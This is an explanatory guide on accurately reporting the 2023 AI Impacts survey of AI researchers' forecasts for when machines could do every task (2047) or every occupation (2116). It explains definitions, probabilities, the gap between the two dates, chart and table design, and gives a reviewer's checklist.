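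Grace and colleagues follow the AAPOR code's rule about wording and order in their journal article. They print both definitions and the assumption about disruption, and they list the five occupations that came before the FAOL question. The code covers this kind of earlier material, but almost no one who cites 2116 mentions the occupations. The code doesn't bind journalists or officials who cite the survey, and a one-sentence citation can't include a whole questionnaire, but the code is a good guide to what a longer citation should keep.

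The code's other items are easy to satisfy for the 2023 survey, which ran from October 5 to 24. The number of people reported should be the number who answered the cited question, not the total of 2,778 that PYMNTS and VentureBeat give. The item "How the data were processed" should include the answer format.

### Describing the event

Careful writers describe the event before naming it, or leave the name out, because "high-level machine intelligence" means different things in different surveys and "full automation of labor" sounds like a forecast of mass unemployment. The AI Impacts wiki has one-sentence definitions of both milestones that work well in a short text. A writer only needs to add that both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

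The choice of verb matters as much as the choice of noun in reporting these forecasts. A writer can accurately say that machines "could do" or "will be able to do" the work by a given date, but not that they "will replace" workers by then, because the survey gives no date for replacement.

"AI researchers" also describes the respondents better than "experts." Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may lack knowledge of the nontechnical factors that affect progress. Readers who see "experts" beside a date will probably assume that the respondents are skilled at predicting dates.

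### Giving both dates

Writers who want to know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have a reason to prefer the HLMI date, because a machine that can do every task sounds more like AGI than an economy in which machines could do every job. The HLMI date is also better measured.

HLMI resembles AGI less closely than it appears to. RAND's researchers define AGI primarily as systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, and "most" is a much lower bar than "every." By that definition, both ESPAI milestones would come later than AGI. But respondents may have pictured only well-defined tasks. In that case, HLMI could arrive before machines can do the whole job of an AI researcher, and many people would not call such machines AGI. Writers can still lead with HLMI if they describe the event and give the FAOL date next to it.

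Leaving out the FAOL date would hide the best available evidence that the HLMI date depends on the wording of the question. But printing 2116 next to 2047 with equal precision can make a badly measured number look as reliable as a better one. A writer can signal the difference in quality by giving the FAOL date as "after 2100" in the main text and putting 2116 in a table. Another option is to give the average answer from the fixed-years format, which was about a 25% chance by 2073.

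To prevent selective citation, Adamczewski suggests combining the answers to both questions, which gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. For writers with little space, the shortest suggested wording is that AI experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103." Adamczewski sensibly gives two points on the curve and advises against reporting a single year. But the sentence doesn't mention that the researchers answered two different questions, or that the range has only a 60% chance of containing the date. A reader could mistake the range for the gap between optimists and pessimists. The longer version adds the spread of individual forecasts and refers to "all tasks or occupations," but it also leaves out how far apart the two sets of answers were.

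### Showing how uncertain each forecast is

A report that gives a 50% date should also give at least one other point from the same forecast. The 10% date is usually the best choice, because it falls in the near future, when most readers could still act on it. Giving both dates also makes it harder to mistake either one for a prediction that the event will happen that year.

A pooled forecast also hides how widely individual researchers' dates vary, so writing that "AI researchers expect" a particular year can mislead readers about how much the researchers agree.

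Journalists sometimes report a majority as a consensus. In *Katja Grace*, a TIME profile, Pillay (2024) wrote that AI researchers' views about the future vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research." According to PYMNTS, just over 70% of respondents thought that such research deserved greater priority, which means more than a quarter did not.

The confidence band in AI Impacts' charts does not measure how widely researchers' forecasts are spread. Grace and colleagues warn that the band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because more people answered, not because their predictions converged. Such a band narrows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. The HLMI question had 461 answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, so the band would be about half as wide even if researchers disagreed exactly as much as before.

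### What the years between the two dates mean

Joining the two dates into a range, such as "experts expect human-level AI between 2047 and 2116," is wrong for both questions, because each group of researchers thought its milestone was more likely to arrive outside those years than within them. In the curves from Adamczewski's rerun of AI Impacts' method, the pooled HLMI forecast gives a 50% chance before 2047 and a little over 80% by 2116, which leaves about 30% for the years between. The pooled FAOL forecast gives just under 20% before 2047 and 50% by 2116, which also leaves about 30%.

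The range is accurately described as "the gap between the answers to two questions." It isn't a confidence interval, because a confidence interval describes how precisely a survey has measured one quantity, and these are two quantities. It also doesn't measure how much experts disagree, because it comes from the difference between the questions, not from differences between the two groups of experts.

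Writers who mention the gap should also say that its cause is unknown. If they favor one explanation, they can give it as an opinion.

### When there is room for only one number

Policymakers often ask for a single number. If a writer refuses to give one, someone else may pick it, so it is more reasonable to ask what the number is for. RAND researchers describe 2024 exercises in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Officials who receive "2047" without a definition don't know what is forecast for that year, so they can't tell how much time they have to prepare for it.

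For many decisions, a probability by a fixed year is more useful than a date. Suppose a ministry is planning teacher training up to 2043. In the 2023 survey's fixed-years format, researchers on average gave a 35% chance that machines would be able to do every task by then, and a 12% chance that they would be able to do every occupation. The ministry could report the chance as "between about one in eight and one in three, depending on how the question was worded."

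These percentages are averages of numbers respondents entered themselves, so they don't depend on a fitted curve, and both answers fit in one short phrase. Their disadvantage is that the fixed-years format produced later forecasts than the other format, so the pooled HLMI forecast would give a higher chance by 2043.

A ministry worried about unemployment may need a forecast of adoption. ESPAI doesn't have one, and a writer should tell the ministry so instead of offering 2116 as a substitute. RAND's researchers suggest that labor policy can follow observed effects, such as job losses, whereas safety policy should respond to what AI systems can do.

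RAND's researchers also advise planners to prepare for several plausible scenarios instead of optimizing around one estimate. Planners can apply this advice by using both forecasts. The HLMI group's forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 is a reason to have a plan for an early arrival, and the FAOL forecast is a reason not to make irreversible commitments that make sense only if machines can soon do every job.

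### One sentence rewritten

Consider an invented but typical sentence:

> A survey of 2,778 experts predicts that AGI will arrive by 2047.

Only 1,714 of the 2,778 researchers' answers went into that date. AI Impacts didn't ask them about AGI. The forecast was a 50% chance, which is not a prediction that something "will arrive." The sentence also leaves out the survey date, the assumption about science and the answers to the other question. A writer with room for a full paragraph could replace it with this one:

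In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% of those it contacted responded. It asked one random group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. The 1,714 usable answers, pooled, gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It asked another random group about particular jobs, then asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The 774 usable answers to that last question, pooled, gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. Among researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 2030 to 2073 for tasks and from 2043 to 2223 for occupations. The pooled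 dates average two answer formats. For tasks, one format alone would have put the 50% date at 2040 and the other at 2057. No one knows why the tasks and occupations questions produced such different dates.

In a summary or a speech, two sentences are enough:

> AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if nothing seriously disrupts science. Similar researchers who were instead asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116, and no one knows why the two dates are so far apart.

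A table that compares several surveys can hold the same information in one row:

| Survey | Machines could do every task | Machines could do every occupation | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 (1,714 answers) | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 (774 answers) | Separate random groups; feasibility, not adoption; first question assumes no major disruption to science; pooled from two answer formats; cause of the gap unknown |

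Even a headline can include both dates, for example "AI researchers say 2047 or 2116 for machines that beat humans at all work, depending on the question." This example leaves out that the dates are for a 50% chance, so the first sentence of the article has to include that.

None of these versions calls the 2023 dates the latest, because AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey. A writer who adds that survey should put both of its dates in a second row, so that readers can compare each milestone's dates across the two surveys.

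Charts can also make the HLMI and FAOL forecasts look much closer than they are. Grace and colleagues draw them in separate panels, with years labeled from 2025 to 2100 in one and from 2050 to 2200 in the other. Drawing both curves on the same axis would make the gap obvious, and a dashed line for FAOL after 2073 would show where half of the respondents' answers stop. Shading the middle half of individual forecasts, as Adamczewski does, is more informative than showing a confidence band.

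### A checklist for reviewers

Someone reviewing a draft can check most citations of ESPAI in a few minutes with the questionnaire open. A "no" to any of these questions could mislead readers about the result, so the author should fix it before publication:

- Does the text describe the event as machines being able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people?
- Does the definition come from the same survey as the date?
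- Does the wording make clear that the forecast is about what machines could do, not about jobs they will have taken?
- Does each date have a probability attached?
- Have probabilities stayed probabilities, without turning into percentages of researchers?
- Does the text give both dates, or at least explain why it gives only one?
- Does it avoid presenting 2047 to 2116 as a range of expert opinion, a confidence interval or the period in which researchers expect the event?
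- If it explains the gap, does it present the explanation as a possibility?
- If it claims that forecasts have moved, does it compare the same milestone in two named survey years?

The remaining details matter less in a short mention, but a report that relies on the forecast should include them:

- The month when researchers answered, as well as the year of publication
- The number of answers to the question cited
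- The assumption about disruption to science, which applies only to HLMI
- The questions about particular occupations that came before FAOL
- The 10% dates
- The spread of individual answers
- The answer format and the pooling method
- Any later survey in the series
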